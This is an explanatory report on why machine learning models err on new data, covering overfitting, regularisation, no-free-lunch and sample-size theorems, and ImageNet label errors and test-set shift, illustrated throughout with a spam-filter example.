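# Why machine learning models make errors on new data, when fitting the training data less closely helps, and what follows for security

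## Training error, test error and the two claims to be tested

Machine learning means building computer programs that learn their behaviour from examples. Someone making a spam filter could write the rules by hand, such as blocking any email with "lottery" in the subject line. Or they could collect emails that people have already marked as spam or not spam, and have a program find a rule that reproduces the marks. The result is called a model, and its users judge it by how well it classifies emails outside the collection. It nearly always gets some of them wrong. Much of the work in machine learning goes into reducing these errors, and one of the oldest methods, though it seems odd at first, is to keep the model from matching its examples as closely as it could.

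Some of the remaining errors matter much more than others. An advertisement that gets through wastes a second of its reader's time, but an email with malicious software attached can compromise a company's network. The sender of that email can also keep rewriting it until a version gets through.

### A spam filter and its error rates

Suppose an office has 1,500 labelled emails and trains a filter on 1,000 of them. Training adjusts the filter's internal numbers, called parameters, so that its verdicts match the labels as closely as the procedure allows. The *training error* is the share of those 1,000 emails that the trained filter gets wrong. The *test error* is the share it gets wrong among the other 500, which the office kept out of training. If the filter gets 20 of the 1,000 and 25 of the 500 wrong, its training error is 2% and its test error is 5%.

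The office wants to know the filter's *true error*. If f(x) is the filter's verdict on an email x and y is the correct label, the true error is the probability that f(x) ≠ y for an email drawn at random from all the mail the office might receive. Nobody can compute this, because nobody has all that mail. The test error estimates it, but the estimate is subject to chance. With 25 mistakes in 500 emails, the test error is 5% and its standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 500), about one percentage point, so the true error could plausibly be 3% or 7%.

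The estimate is reliable only if the 500 emails resemble future mail. If they don't, the office faces *distribution shift*, a difference between the data used to develop a model and the data it is later applied to. The estimate also depends on nobody having used the 500 emails to make choices about the filter. If the office tries fifty filters on them and keeps the best, it has chosen partly by luck, and the estimate will tend to be too optimistic. In *Machine Learning*, a review for particle physicists, Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025) therefore reserve a further set of examples, the validation set, for decisions about the model.

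Training error is a much worse guide. The online textbook Dive into Deep Learning gives an example with nothing to learn. A fair coin is tossed six times and lands heads, tails, tails, tails, heads, tails. The best fit to this record is "always tails", which is wrong on two of the six tosses, a training error of one third. Its true error is one half, as it is for every other way of guessing a fair coin. So even a model too simple to memorise anything can have a training error below its true error.

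Some emails, like the coin, have a minimum error above zero. Suppose 70% of readers would call a newsletter spam. A filter that blocks it is wrong for 30% of readers, and one that lets it through is wrong for 70%, so no filter can do better than 30% on that email, however many examples it learns from. The average of this minimum over all the mail is the *Bayes error*, the lowest error any predictor could reach. If p(x) is the share of readers who would call email x spam, the Bayes error is the average of the smaller of p(x) and 1 − p(x). If one in ten of an office's emails is as contentious as the newsletter, and everybody agrees about the rest, the Bayes error is 3%.

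That floor depends on the filter's inputs. If the filter received the recipient's identity as well as the text, much of the disagreement might disappear, because the same reader may well give the same answer every time.

A single error rate also combines two kinds of mistake. A *false positive* is a legitimate email that the filter blocks, and a *false negative* is spam that it lets through. Suppose 200 of the 500 held-out emails are spam, and the 25 mistakes are 15 false negatives and 10 false positives. The filter then misses 7.5% of the spam and blocks 3.3% of the legitimate email. Most filters give each email a score and block those that score above a threshold. The office can move the threshold to trade one kind of mistake for the other, but it usually cannot eliminate both that way.

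### Fitting too closely, and holding back

How closely a filter can fit its 1,000 emails depends on its *capacity*, the range of rules it can represent. A filter with a separate weight for each of 20,000 words has far more capacity than one that looks for a single word, and it can use that capacity to fit mistakes in the data. Suppose someone labelled a legitimate email as spam by mistake, and it is the only email containing the surname Hargreaves. The filter can fit the wrong label by putting a large weight on that name, but it may then send later emails that mention the Hargreaves account to the junk folder. This is *overfitting*, which means fitting accidents of the training sample in a way that raises error on new data. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization* describes it as fitting closer to the training data than to the underlying distribution.

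*Regularisation* is the usual remedy. It covers any change to training that favours simpler or smaller solutions over the closest fit. One common form has the computer minimise

(average loss on the training emails) + λ × (sum of the squared weights),

where the loss is a smooth measure of how far each verdict lies from its label, and λ is a number that the office chooses. A large weight now has a price. For a phrase like "unclaimed prize", which turns up in eighty spam emails, the price is worth paying, since the weight improves eighty verdicts. For Hargreaves it improves one, and the filter leaves the weight small and the mislabelled email "wrong". Another form is early stopping, in which the trainer watches the error on the validation set and halts when it no longer falls.

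Textbooks often include success in the definition of regularization. The course notes *Regularization* quote a definition by Goodfellow and others, in which a modification counts as regularization if its purpose is to reduce error on new data but not on the training data. It is safer to define regularization by what the change does to training, because whether it lowers test error must be tested in each case.

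The filter behaves quite differently as λ increases from zero. The figures below are invented and assume an office where 40% of the mail is spam.

| Strength of the penalty | Training error | Test error | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 9% | Overfitting |
| Moderate | 2% | 5% | Deliberate underfitting |
| Heavy | 15% | 16% | Underfitting, in the textbook sense |
| Overwhelming | 40% | 40% | The filter calls everything "not spam" |

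People use "underfitting" for both of the middle rows, which causes confusion. Duarte and colleagues, like most textbooks, use the word for a model held back so much that it fails to capture the relationship between inputs and labels, so its error is large on both old and new data. *Deliberate underfitting* means holding the model back from the closest fit it could reach, to the point where error on new data is lowest. The filter in the second row fits its examples less closely than it could, and the office benefits because the filter makes fewer errors on new data.

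The same pattern appears when the designer limits capacity directly. In *Generalization*, a set of Boston University lecture slides, Gardos (2026) fits polynomials of increasing order to a set of points. The test error falls to a minimum at order 3 and then rises.

*Interpolation* means fitting every training example exactly, as the filter in the first row does. It describes only the training data, whereas overfitting concerns new data. *Memorizing without overfitting* (2020) analysed two kinds of model and found that interpolation and overfitting occur together in models with fewer parameters than they need to fit everything. In larger models, either can occur without the other, and adding parameters beyond the point of exact fit can improve performance.

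### A filter that guards something

A *learned security boundary* is a trained model whose output decides whether an input or an action gets through. A spam filter is one when an office relies on it to stop malicious attachments. Older security mechanisms mostly apply a fixed rule instead of learning from examples. A password check, for instance, compares what somebody typed with what the system has on record (in practice, scrambled versions of the two) and grants access only if they match. This rule determines the right answer for every possible string in advance, and a correctly written program gives that answer every time.

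A thief with a stolen password can pass a password check. The check has still worked correctly, because it tests only whether someone knows the password, and knowing the password doesn't prove that they own the account. A spam filter has no such exact test. What counts as malicious is defined only by people's judgement and a finite set of labels, and the filter approximates it. When the filter lets through a malicious attachment, there may be no bug in the program, which can run as its designers intended and still give the wrong answer.

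### The two claims

Both claims appear in *The machine learning paradox*, a short essay by Mike Loukides that the technology publisher O'Reilly released on June 1, 2017. Loukides wrote for people about to use machine learning systems in courts and police work as well as in shops, and he sensibly advised them to ask how much error is tolerable, who bears it, and what reducing it would take. He allowed that machines might outperform people but argued, in two steps, that they could not be perfect.

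The first claim is that a system that works in the world cannot be completely accurate on its training data. Loukides argued that a system with 100% accuracy on the training set "will always do poorly" on anything else, whatever the size of the set, because it has memorised its examples. He compared this to finding an equation that runs through every point on a chart of stock prices. Such an equation always exists, but it does not help predict tomorrow's price.

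This was a strong version of a common view. *ESL ch7*, a reader's notes on the textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, says that a model with zero training error will "typically" generalise poorly, and *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019) observes that people commonly take zero training error as a sign of overfitting. The trouble with the strong version is that it replaces "typically" with "always". Loukides cited *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) for support. Its experiments with image classifiers need a close look, since they include networks that fit every training label and still predict well.

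A much older method casts doubt on "always". Suppose two filters both store all 1,000 emails with their labels. The first gives each stored email its stored label and passes everything else as honest. Its training error is zero, but it misses every new spam, just as Loukides warned. The second gives a new email the label of the closest stored one. Its training error is also zero, since the closest match to a stored email is that email itself. Yet Fleuret points out in his lecture slides, *Over and under fitting*, that under mild assumptions its test error settles below twice the Bayes error as the number of examples grows without limit.

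The contentious newsletter shows where the factor of two comes from. With enough examples, the closest match is practically the same newsletter, and its label is one reader's opinion, which is "spam" with probability 0.7. The next reader disagrees with probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, or 42%, compared with the unavoidable error rate of 30%. Where readers nearly all agree, the copied label is nearly always right. This result assumes unlimited data, so it may not hold for a filter with 1,000 emails. Still, memorising the examples does not by itself ruin a model, and much depends on what the model predicts for inputs that fall between them.

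A filter that gives each email a single verdict cannot reach full training accuracy if the training data contains two identical emails with opposite labels, because it must get one of them wrong.

The second claim is that no learned system will ever be perfectly accurate in the real world. Loukides thought that many applications could reach 90–95% accuracy, perhaps 99%, but never 100%. He based this partly on the first claim, reasoning that a system that cannot get its own examples right will not get new ones right either. That argument fails if the first claim is false. The conclusion could still be true, and the contentious newsletter is enough to prove it for any office that receives one.

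He also appealed to the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the share of spam caught against the share of honest mail blocked as the threshold moves. He took this curve to show that nobody can have zero false positives and zero false negatives together. The curve alone doesn't show this, because if every spam email scores above every honest one, some threshold between them makes no mistakes. A perfect threshold is impossible only when the scores overlap, and whether overlap is avoidable depends on the problem and on what the model has learned about it.

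The second claim is better supported as a report of experience. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University describe zero error on future data as the ideal and add that "we basically never achieve this". Even if a model did achieve it, that would be hard to confirm. A filter that makes no mistakes on 500 held-out emails could still have a true error of 0.6%, since a filter with that error rate would classify all 500 correctly about one time in twenty.

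In security, the second claim becomes a warning that any learned filter must let something through. This holds only for a filter that also has to pass honest mail, since one that blocks all mail lets nothing through, and it leaves open whether an attacker can find the gaps. In *The Spherical Cow of ML Security*, Sven Cattell, president of the machine-learning security group AI Village, starts from the premise that no classifier is 100% accurate and asks vendors to guarantee a measured error rate and a time for repairs. He also warns that averages can mislead. A product that catches 99.995% of all malware may catch only 99.0% of ransomware, the kind its customer fears most, which makes its miss rate there 200 times its overall rate.

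This report uses nine cases to test the two claims. The first is a yes-or-no rule learned from only some of its inputs, which shows how much error remains when a model cannot see everything that decides the label. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and other test sets are used to examine how much of the measured error is due to the model. The batting averages of eighteen baseball players show how a worse fit can predict better. The next two cases examine whether fitting the training data less closely also helps language models trained repeatedly on a limited text, and whether image classifiers that fit every training label need it at all. Rare facts and rare kinds of image show when fitting less closely reduces accuracy. Two concentric spheres are used to examine how near the closest error is when errors are very rare. Spam filters and intrusion detectors show what changes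 when an opponent chooses the inputs. The last case, filters and language models that read hostile text, is used to examine whether a learned boundary can withstand attack.

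## A yes-or-no rule learned from only some of its inputs

The contentious newsletter caused errors because readers disagreed about it. Suppose now that readers agree about every email, the information the filter receives fully determines the correct label, and the training labels contain no mistakes. The Bayes error is then zero, so a perfect filter exists. The filter the office trains may still make mistakes, because it has to judge kinds of email that were missing from its training data.

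### Four kinds of email

As a small example, a spam filter might receive only two facts about each email, whether the recipient knows the sender and whether the email contains a link. There are four kinds of email, but the training data contain only two. Emails from known senders without a link are legitimate, and emails from unknown senders with a link are spam. Four rules fit these data exactly, and they differ only in how they label the two kinds that the filter has not seen.

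| Rule | Known sender, link | Unknown sender, no link |
|---|---|---|
| Block if the sender is unknown and there is a link | honest | honest |
| Block if there is a link | spam | honest |
| Block if the sender is unknown | honest | spam |
| Block if either is true | spam | spam |

Suppose the filter learns the rule "block if there is a link". If that is the true rule, the filter makes no mistakes on the two unseen kinds. If the true rule is "block if the sender is unknown", it gets both wrong, and under each of the other two rules it gets one wrong. Its average error over the four possible rules is one half. Every other filter has the same average, because whatever its two answers are, one of the four rules matches both, two match one, and one matches neither.

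*The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) uses bowls of oatmeal for this count. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not. For someone who has tasted six of the eight kinds, there are four possible labellings of the last two. Averaged over those four, every way of learning from the six gets half of the remaining labels right. More data does not improve this average for the kinds that remain unseen. In the 1990s, David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved general versions of this result, known as *no-free-lunch theorems*.

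The average error of one half applies only to unseen inputs. If the four kinds of email are equally common, the filter's average true error is one quarter, because the training data gave it the correct answer for half of the mail. Wolpert preferred to exclude seen inputs when measuring error, while most of learning theory includes them.

Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. A filter that follows a pattern in its training data would do no better than one that does the opposite. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this average gives every labelling equal weight. That treats each unseen label as a fair coin toss, unrelated to the training data, which amounts to assuming from the start that learning is impossible. They accept the weaker conclusion that no procedure working from data alone can succeed in every situation. Each procedure has to favour some rules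 over others, a preference called its *inductive bias*.

The office could supply such a bias by allowing only rules that use a single fact. Two candidates then remain, and one more email decides between them. If an email with a link from a known sender turns out to be honest, the rule must be "block if the sender is unknown". The filter will then also block emails from unknown senders without a link, though none were in its training data. But if the true rule is "block if either is true", the filter cannot represent it and will stay wrong about one kind of email however long it trains.

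### The worst case for any learner

The assumption of equal weights is easy to reject, but a second kind of no-free-lunch theorem doesn't depend on it. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (Hazan, 2019) gives a version with explicit constants. For any learner given m training examples from a set of 2m possible inputs, where 2m is more than four, there is a true rule and a distribution of inputs for which the learner has a true error of at least 1/10 with probability at least 1/10.

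In the proof, the 2m inputs are equally likely, and a fair coin toss for each input decides the true rule's answer. The m examples cover at most half of the inputs, so a new input is unseen with probability at least 1/2. The examples give no information about the coin toss for an unseen input, so the learner is wrong there with probability 1/2. Its error, averaged over all the rules and samples, is therefore at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. An average cannot exceed every value in it, so for at least one rule the learner's error, averaged over the samples, is 1/4 or more. The coin tosses serve only to show that such a rule exists, and the theorem makes no assumption about how often such rules occur.

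The last step is to turn the average error into a probability. If the error is at least 1/10 with probability p, the average is at most p × 1 + (1 − p) × 1/10. For this to be at least 1/4, p must be at least 1/6, which is higher than the probability stated in the theorem.

With ten yes-or-no facts there are 1,024 kinds of email. If they are equally common, 512 random training emails will repeat some kinds and leave out about 61% of the 1,024, so the average error over coin-toss rules is about 30%. But the rule that defeats one learner need not defeat another, because a learner whose bias happens to favour that rule would get everything right. So the theorem doesn't identify any problem that is hard for every learner.

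### How many examples are enough

Most learners choose from a limited set of rules, and the number of examples they need depends on how varied that set is. The standard measure of this variety is the *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. A set of rules *shatters* a group of inputs if, for every way of labelling the group, some rule in the set produces exactly those labels. The VC dimension, d, is the size of the largest group that the set can shatter (Hanneke, 2015, *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*).

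Suppose a filter gives each email a fixed score and blocks those at or above a cut-off, and training chooses only the cut-off. An email with a score of 3 is blocked if the cut-off is 2 and let through if it is 4, so both labels are possible. But if a second email has a score of 7, no cut-off blocks the first and lets the second through. The VC dimension of these filters is therefore 1. If the filter instead blocks scores between two adjustable limits, the dimension is 2. A filter with an adjustable weight for each of 20,000 words, plus a cut-off, has a dimension of 20,001. The set of all possible rules for 1,024 kinds of email has a dimension of 1,024.

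The guarantees assume that the examples are independent draws from a single distribution, which the learner does not know and which stays the same over time. *Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008) lists these assumptions and gives drug discovery as an example of a violation, because chemists choose by hand which compounds to test, so the labelled compounds are not a random sample.

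Suppose these assumptions hold and one rule in the set is perfect. Let δ be the risk that the office accepts of drawing an unlucky training sample. After n examples, the smallest error that any learner can guarantee in the worst case is of order

(d + log(1/δ)) / n.

"Of order" means that the upper and lower bounds both have this form and differ only by a constant factor. Hanneke cites explicit constants for the lower bound. When ε is at most 1/8 and δ is at most 1/100, a learner needs at least the larger of (d − 1)/(32ε) and ((1 − ε)/ε) × ln(1/δ) examples to guarantee an error of at most ε. For an error of 5% with 99% confidence, the filter with one cut-off needs at least 88 emails, and the filter with 20,000 word weights needs at least 12,500. Halving the error to 2.5% doubles the minimum for the word-weight filter to 25,000.

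The part of the bound that grows with d comes from rare inputs. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) gives a construction in which one very common input takes up most of the probability and d rare ones share the remaining 4ε. With ε at 5% and 1,000 rare kinds of email, the rare kinds make up 20% of the mail, and each accounts for one email in 5,000. After 2,500 training emails the filter has seen only about 39% of them. If it has to guess the rest, its average error is about 6%. (Rare kinds of example also cause trouble in real image collections.)

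Picking any rule in the set that fits every training example is almost enough to achieve the upper bound. Researchers showed in the 1980s that this method needs at most on the order of (d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε examples. Under the stated assumptions, a filter with zero training error is therefore guaranteed to have low true error, as long as the sample is large compared with d. This contradicts Loukides's claim, made nearly thirty years later, that a model with no training errors always does poorly on new data.

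The extra log(1/ε) comes from using the simple method. According to *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026), learners that must output a rule from the set cannot avoid it in general. Hanneke removed it by training many rules on overlapping parts of the data and taking their majority vote on each input. *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (Rawal and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) proves that three rules are enough. The learner splits the data into thirds, finds a rule for each third that fits it exactly, and takes the majority vote. The vote is wrong only on inputs where at least two of the three rules are wrong.

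Their theorem bounds the error by 10⁷ × (d + log(1/δ))/n, which can greatly overstate how many examples are needed. For the filter with one cut-off, at 5% error and 99% confidence, the bound requires about 1.1 billion emails. But 90 are enough if the filter places its cut-off at the lowest score of any spam in the training data. It then misses only the spam that scores between the true cut-off and its own, so its error can exceed 5% only if no training email fell in the 5% of mail just above the true cut-off. The chance of that is 0.95ⁿ, which drops below 1% at n = 90. The factor of ten million in the bound comes from the proof. The formula is useful for predicting that a set of rules with twice the dimension will need about twice the data in the worst case, but not for estimating the actual number of examples needed.

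Learning takes more examples when the labels are noisy. If no rule in the set is perfect, a learner can only get its error to within ε of the best rule's error, and the number of examples it needs grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. Halving ε therefore takes four times as much data. More data does not reduce the error of the best rule itself.

### How real data differ from the worst case

Goldblum, Finzi and others question whether the rules in the averaging argument resemble the ones people want to learn. They measure the rules by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given piece of data. Writing out the labels for 1,024 kinds of email takes 1,024 bits. A rule like "block if there is a link" needs far fewer bits in a suitable language, but such rules are a tiny minority. If coin tosses choose the labels, the chance that a program at least 20 bits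 shorter than the full list can produce them is at most one in about 500,000. Nearly all the rules in an average over all labellings therefore have no pattern to find.

Real labels do have patterns. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2024), the researchers trained neural networks on tables of data and on two collections of small images, then counted the bits needed to store each network together with corrections for its mistakes. For most of the datasets, this took far fewer bits than listing the labels, which would almost never happen with random labels. They also rearranged tables on subjects such as airline delays into the shape of pictures, and networks designed for images still learned from them, even though the tables had no spatial structure. The researchers conclude that one flexible learner with a preference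 for simple rules can handle a wide range of problems.

This is good evidence that the average does not describe what happens in practice. It is weaker evidence about the next dataset, because people tend to collect and publish data in which they expect to find a pattern. The worst-case theorem still holds, since it requires only that one bad rule exist.

Uneven data can help in another way. In *Overfitting has a limitation*, Suzuki and Wang (2025) measure unevenness with *Rényi entropy*, which can be converted into an effective number of different inputs. In one version, this number is the square of Σ√q, where q is the probability of each input. If all 1,024 kinds of email are equally common, the effective number is 1,024. If sixteen kinds share 99% of the mail equally and the other 1,008 share the last 1% equally, it is about 51. They prove that the data needed to keep true error close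 to training error grows roughly in proportion to the effective number, however large the model is. They also prove a matching no-free-lunch theorem. For any sample size n, some distribution with an effective number of at most 2n leaves the learner with an average error of at least 1/4.

The result is hard to use. Suzuki and Wang's sufficient sample size for a gap below ten percentage points with 99% confidence includes a term that is already about 1.2 billion examples, whatever the distribution. The theorem does not cover learners that make random choices during training, as most neural-network training does. Suzuki and Wang also concede that estimating the entropy reliably would take at least as much data as learning the task, so the theory cannot in practice explain why existing large models succeed.

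*A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) gives another reason the worst-case bounds are pessimistic, which is that they let the distribution change with the sample size. The construction with rare emails chooses their frequency to suit the target error, so the distribution gets harder to learn from as the sample grows. An office, by contrast, collects more mail from the same stream. The paper examines how fast the error falls when the problem stays fixed, again assuming that the set of rules contains perfect or nearly perfect ones. Apart from trivial sets, there are only three possibilities. For some sets of rules, including every finite one, the error can fall exponentially. For others, such as cut-offs on a continuous score, the best general guarantee is that it falls in proportion to 1/n. For the richest sets, the error still goes to zero but can do so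 arbitrarily slowly.

The four kinds of email are an example of the exponential case. If they are equally common, the chance that a given kind is still missing after n emails is (3/4)ⁿ, or about 0.3% after twenty. *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (Hanneke and Moran, 2026) extended the theory to noisy labels, where the learner's excess error over the best rule shrinks. This excess can still fall exponentially for finite sets of rules. An office can't use these results to decide when to stop collecting emails, because the speed depends on constants that vary between streams of mail, and the office doesn't know the constants for its own.

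### When a finite sample gives a perfect rule

On some problems, a learner can reach zero error and stay there. The simplest case is a complete table. If the office has the correct label for all 1,024 kinds of email, a filter that looks up the answer has a training error of zero and a true error of zero. It has memorised every case, so it never has to generalise. If all kinds were equally common, the office would need about 7,700 emails on average to see each kind at least once. With twenty yes-or-no facts instead of ten, the table has more than a million rows, and with a separate fact for each of 20,000 words, nobody could ever fill it.

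A learner can also predict perfectly on inputs it has never seen. Suppose some of ten switches are connected to a lamp. Flipping a connected switch always reverses the lamp, and the lamp is off when all the switches are off. There are 1,024 possible wirings and 1,024 possible switch settings. Someone who turns on each switch alone, in ten trials, learns which ones are connected and can predict the lamp correctly for the other 1,014 settings. Ten trials are enough because the learner already knows that the lamp follows one of 1,024 orderly rules.

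Random examples can do the same for any finite set of rules, provided that one of them is perfect. Suppose each wrong rule misjudges at least a fraction ε of the mail. A given wrong rule fits n random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one wrong rule fits them all is at most the number of rules times that probability. The course notes *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009) give a sample size on the order of (1/ε) × ln(|C|/δ) for a set of |C| rules, where δ is the allowed chance of failure. If the office knows that a single word out of 20,000 marks all its spam, and every wrong choice of word misjudges at least 1% of the mail, then 1,444 random emails are enough to identify a perfect rule with 99% confidence.

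As a theorem, "no model is perfect" can mean only that for every learner and every sample size, there is some problem, even one without noise, on which that learner will probably make mistakes. The popular version, that every learner makes mistakes on every problem, is false. The table and the switches are counterexamples, and so is a neural network that learns to separate two concentric spheres perfectly when given unlimited training data. Loukides's second claim, that no learned system will be perfectly accurate in the real world, therefore has to rest on facts about the particular task, such as disagreement over labels or kinds of input missing from the training data.

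A rule with zero true error can still give the wrong answer for an email that nobody ever sends, because true error counts only the mail that the office receives. The complete table has no such wrong answers, but the single-word filter may. Its 1,444 emails show that the word marks all the spam in the office's current mail, but a spammer who learns which word it is can leave it out.

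## ImageNet and other test sets: wrong labels, ambiguous inputs and changed data

An office could find the single-word filter from 1,444 emails because every label was correct. Real test sets contain wrong labels, which limit the score even a perfect model can get. If 20 of an office's 500 held-out emails are mislabeled, a filter that judges every email correctly will disagree with those 20 labels, and its measured test error will be 4%.

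ImageNet is useful for studying this problem because researchers have rechecked its labels many times. The benchmark version has 1,000 classes, many of them dog breeds and household objects. Its official test labels are not public, so researchers measure accuracy on its 50,000 validation images instead. *Top-1 accuracy* is the share of images for which the model's first choice matches the label, which is 100% minus the test error.

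The best models now score about 91% on ImageNet. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) names the classifier EVA-02 as the best on this benchmark. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 91.3% for EVA-02, leaving out images that show none of the 1,000 classes. *ViT-5* (2026) reports 86.0% for a network trained only on ImageNet's training images.

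### Wrong labels and how researchers counted them

ImageNet's makers collected pictures from image search engines, then asked crowd workers (people paid for small online tasks) whether a particular object was present. A worker could answer yes even if another label fit the image better. According to *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), annotators choose another label at least as often as the official one for nearly 40% of the images.

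Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels by having a trained network estimate how likely each label was for each image. They flagged the 5,440 images whose official label seemed least plausible compared with an alternative, and five crowd workers checked each one. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers accepted it, which happened for 2,916 images, or 5.83% of the full set.

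Only about half of these have an obvious correction. For 1,428 images, most workers chose the network's predicted label over the original one. For 597 they saw both objects named by the two labels, for 293 they saw neither, and for the other 598 they reached no majority. The count also misses some errors, because nobody checked the 44,560 images that the network had not flagged. Using the same method on ten test sets of pictures, text and sound, the researchers estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong. The estimate was 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits and about 10% for a set of doodles.

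Volkov and colleagues relabelled the entire validation set. Seven trained annotators, with suggestions from several models, marked every object that stands out at first sight. They found that about 12% of the official labels were wrong, including those of the 3.8% of images that showed none of the 1,000 classes. A third of the images showed more than one class. The new labels have mistakes too. In an earlier round, Kisel and colleagues asked annotators to recheck difficult images for which GPT-4o, a language model that accepts pictures, gave a different answer from theirs. In about half of these cases, the annotators adopted the model's answer or added it to their own.

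Correcting the labels raises the accuracy of GPT-5.4, a later model of the same type, from 72.5% to 77.6%, but EVA-02 gains only 0.05 of a percentage point. Volkov and colleagues' figures for different groups of images suggest that EVA-02 gains so little because part of its official score of 91.3% comes from wrong answers that match wrong labels. About 4,150 images show one of the classes, but not the one in the official label. To reach its official score, EVA-02 must give the wrong official label on at least 1,370 of them, even if all its correct answers on other images matched the official labels. It has probably learned some of the same mistakes from ImageNet's training labels, which come from a similar process.

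Something similar happens when a picture has several correct labels. More than three quarters of the pictures that show a desktop computer also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) calculates that, for this class, a model choosing at random among the correct labels would match the official one about 30% of the time. Two leading models of that period matched it 71.1% of the time, so they had learned which of the correct labels ImageNet tends to use.

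### The mistakes that remain

To find out how many of a model's apparent mistakes were real, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) reviewed them by hand in *When does dough become a bagel?*. The model had three billion parameters and an official accuracy of 89.5%. The researchers used about 20,000 validation images for which experts had already listed every acceptable label. The model gave an unlisted answer on 676 of them, and a panel of five reviewers examined each of these answers, sometimes searching the web for the object in the picture.

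The panel decided that 378 of the 676 were real mistakes. In the other 298 cases, the answer was acceptable or unclear, or the label was wrong. The paper's title refers to a picture of unbaked bagels, which ImageNet labels "dough" and the model classified as "bagel". After the review, the model's accuracy on these images rose from 96.3% to 97.9%.

About 40% of the real mistakes were "major", meaning that a person who knew the classes would find them obviously wrong. In one, the model labeled pieces of dough as a jigsaw puzzle. Sorted by type, 64% of the real mistakes were between similar classes, such as two breeds of dog. In another 14%, the object was outside the 1,000 classes and the model gave it the name of a similar class, such as "hamster" for a chinchilla. The surroundings seem to have caused a further 14%, as when the model labeled a desktop computer on a desk that had only a monitor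 and a mouse. The rest involved unusual examples of a class.

The reviewers checked only the images that the model had apparently got wrong, so the review could raise the model's score but not lower it. They would have missed any image where the model's answer matched a wrong label, so the true accuracy may be somewhat lower than 97.9%.

A second model reached 98.6% after the same kind of review. On 1,000 images that people had also labelled, it scored 98.6% and the best person scored 97.4%. Most of that gap came from images of animals and other organisms, and the person did slightly better than the model on objects. Vasudevan and colleagues also collected 68 images on which at least three of four strong models made major mistakes. Another model, with an official accuracy of 91.0%, got 42 of them right. The best official score has barely risen since then, and so many labels are wrong that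 the score is a poor measure of further progress.

They also found exact copies of 797 validation images in the training set, all with labels that differ from the validation labels. A model that repeated the training label for each of these images would get all 797 wrong by the official validation labels, which would add 1.6 percentage points to its test error.

### Estimating the Bayes error from votes

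Some pictures, like the contentious newsletter, have no single right answer, and more careful labelling won't change that. The Bayes error depends on how all possible annotators would divide over each picture, which nobody knows exactly. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) estimates the Bayes error from the shares of votes when several people label each picture. The CIFAR-10H dataset of small photographs makes this possible, with about 50 votes for each one, according to *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025).

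Suppose 50 people label each of four blurred photographs as a cat or a dog, and the votes split 50–0, 50–0, 45–5 and 30–20. The minority shares are 0%, 0%, 10% and 40%, so the estimated Bayes error is their average, 12.5%.

With few voters, the estimate is too low on average. If 30% of all annotators would call a photograph a dog, three voters will be unanimous with probability 0.7³ + 0.3³, or 37%, and the minority share will be zero. Otherwise it will be one third. The estimate averages 0.63 × 1/3, or 21%, when the correct figure is 30%. With only one vote per picture, as in most datasets, the estimate is always zero.

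The votes measure disagreement between people, who may disagree because they don't know the answer. Volkov and colleagues describe a picture of a snake that ImageNet labels as a Saharan horned viper, which looks almost the same as a sidewinder to a non-expert. The annotators traced the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah and changed the label to sidewinder. Crowd workers might well split their votes on this snake, but an expert, or a model that has learned the difference, may be able to name it from the picture. If so, an estimate of the lowest possible error based on the workers' votes would be too high when the label is the true species.

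### A second test set from the same source

Even with perfect labels, a test set measures accuracy only on the kind of picture it contains. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tried to build a second ImageNet test set by repeating the original process. They collected pictures uploaded to the same photo-sharing site, Flickr, at around the same time as the originals. They showed crowd workers grids of 48 pictures and asked which ones belonged to a given class. The share of workers who select a picture is its *selection frequency*. For each class, the researchers chose ten new pictures whose selection frequencies matched those of the original images. The resulting test set of 10,000 pictures is called ImageNetV2.

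Every model did worse on the new test set, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points. The accuracy of the best model at the time fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Chance could not explain drops this large, because the random error with 10,000 images is only about one point either way.

Another possible explanation was overuse of the old test set. Researchers had been choosing models by their scores on the same 50,000 images for years. If this had exaggerated the progress, newer models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. Instead, they gained about 1.1 points on the new images for every point on the old ones, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concede that overuse could still have inflated every model's score on the old set by the same amount.

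They thought it more likely that the new pictures were harder, and built two further versions to test this. With only pictures that at least 70% of workers had selected, average accuracy was 3.2 points lower than on the original test set. With the ten pictures selected most often in each class, it was 2.1 points higher. All three versions came from the same pool, so the choice of pictures alone changed accuracy by about 14 points.

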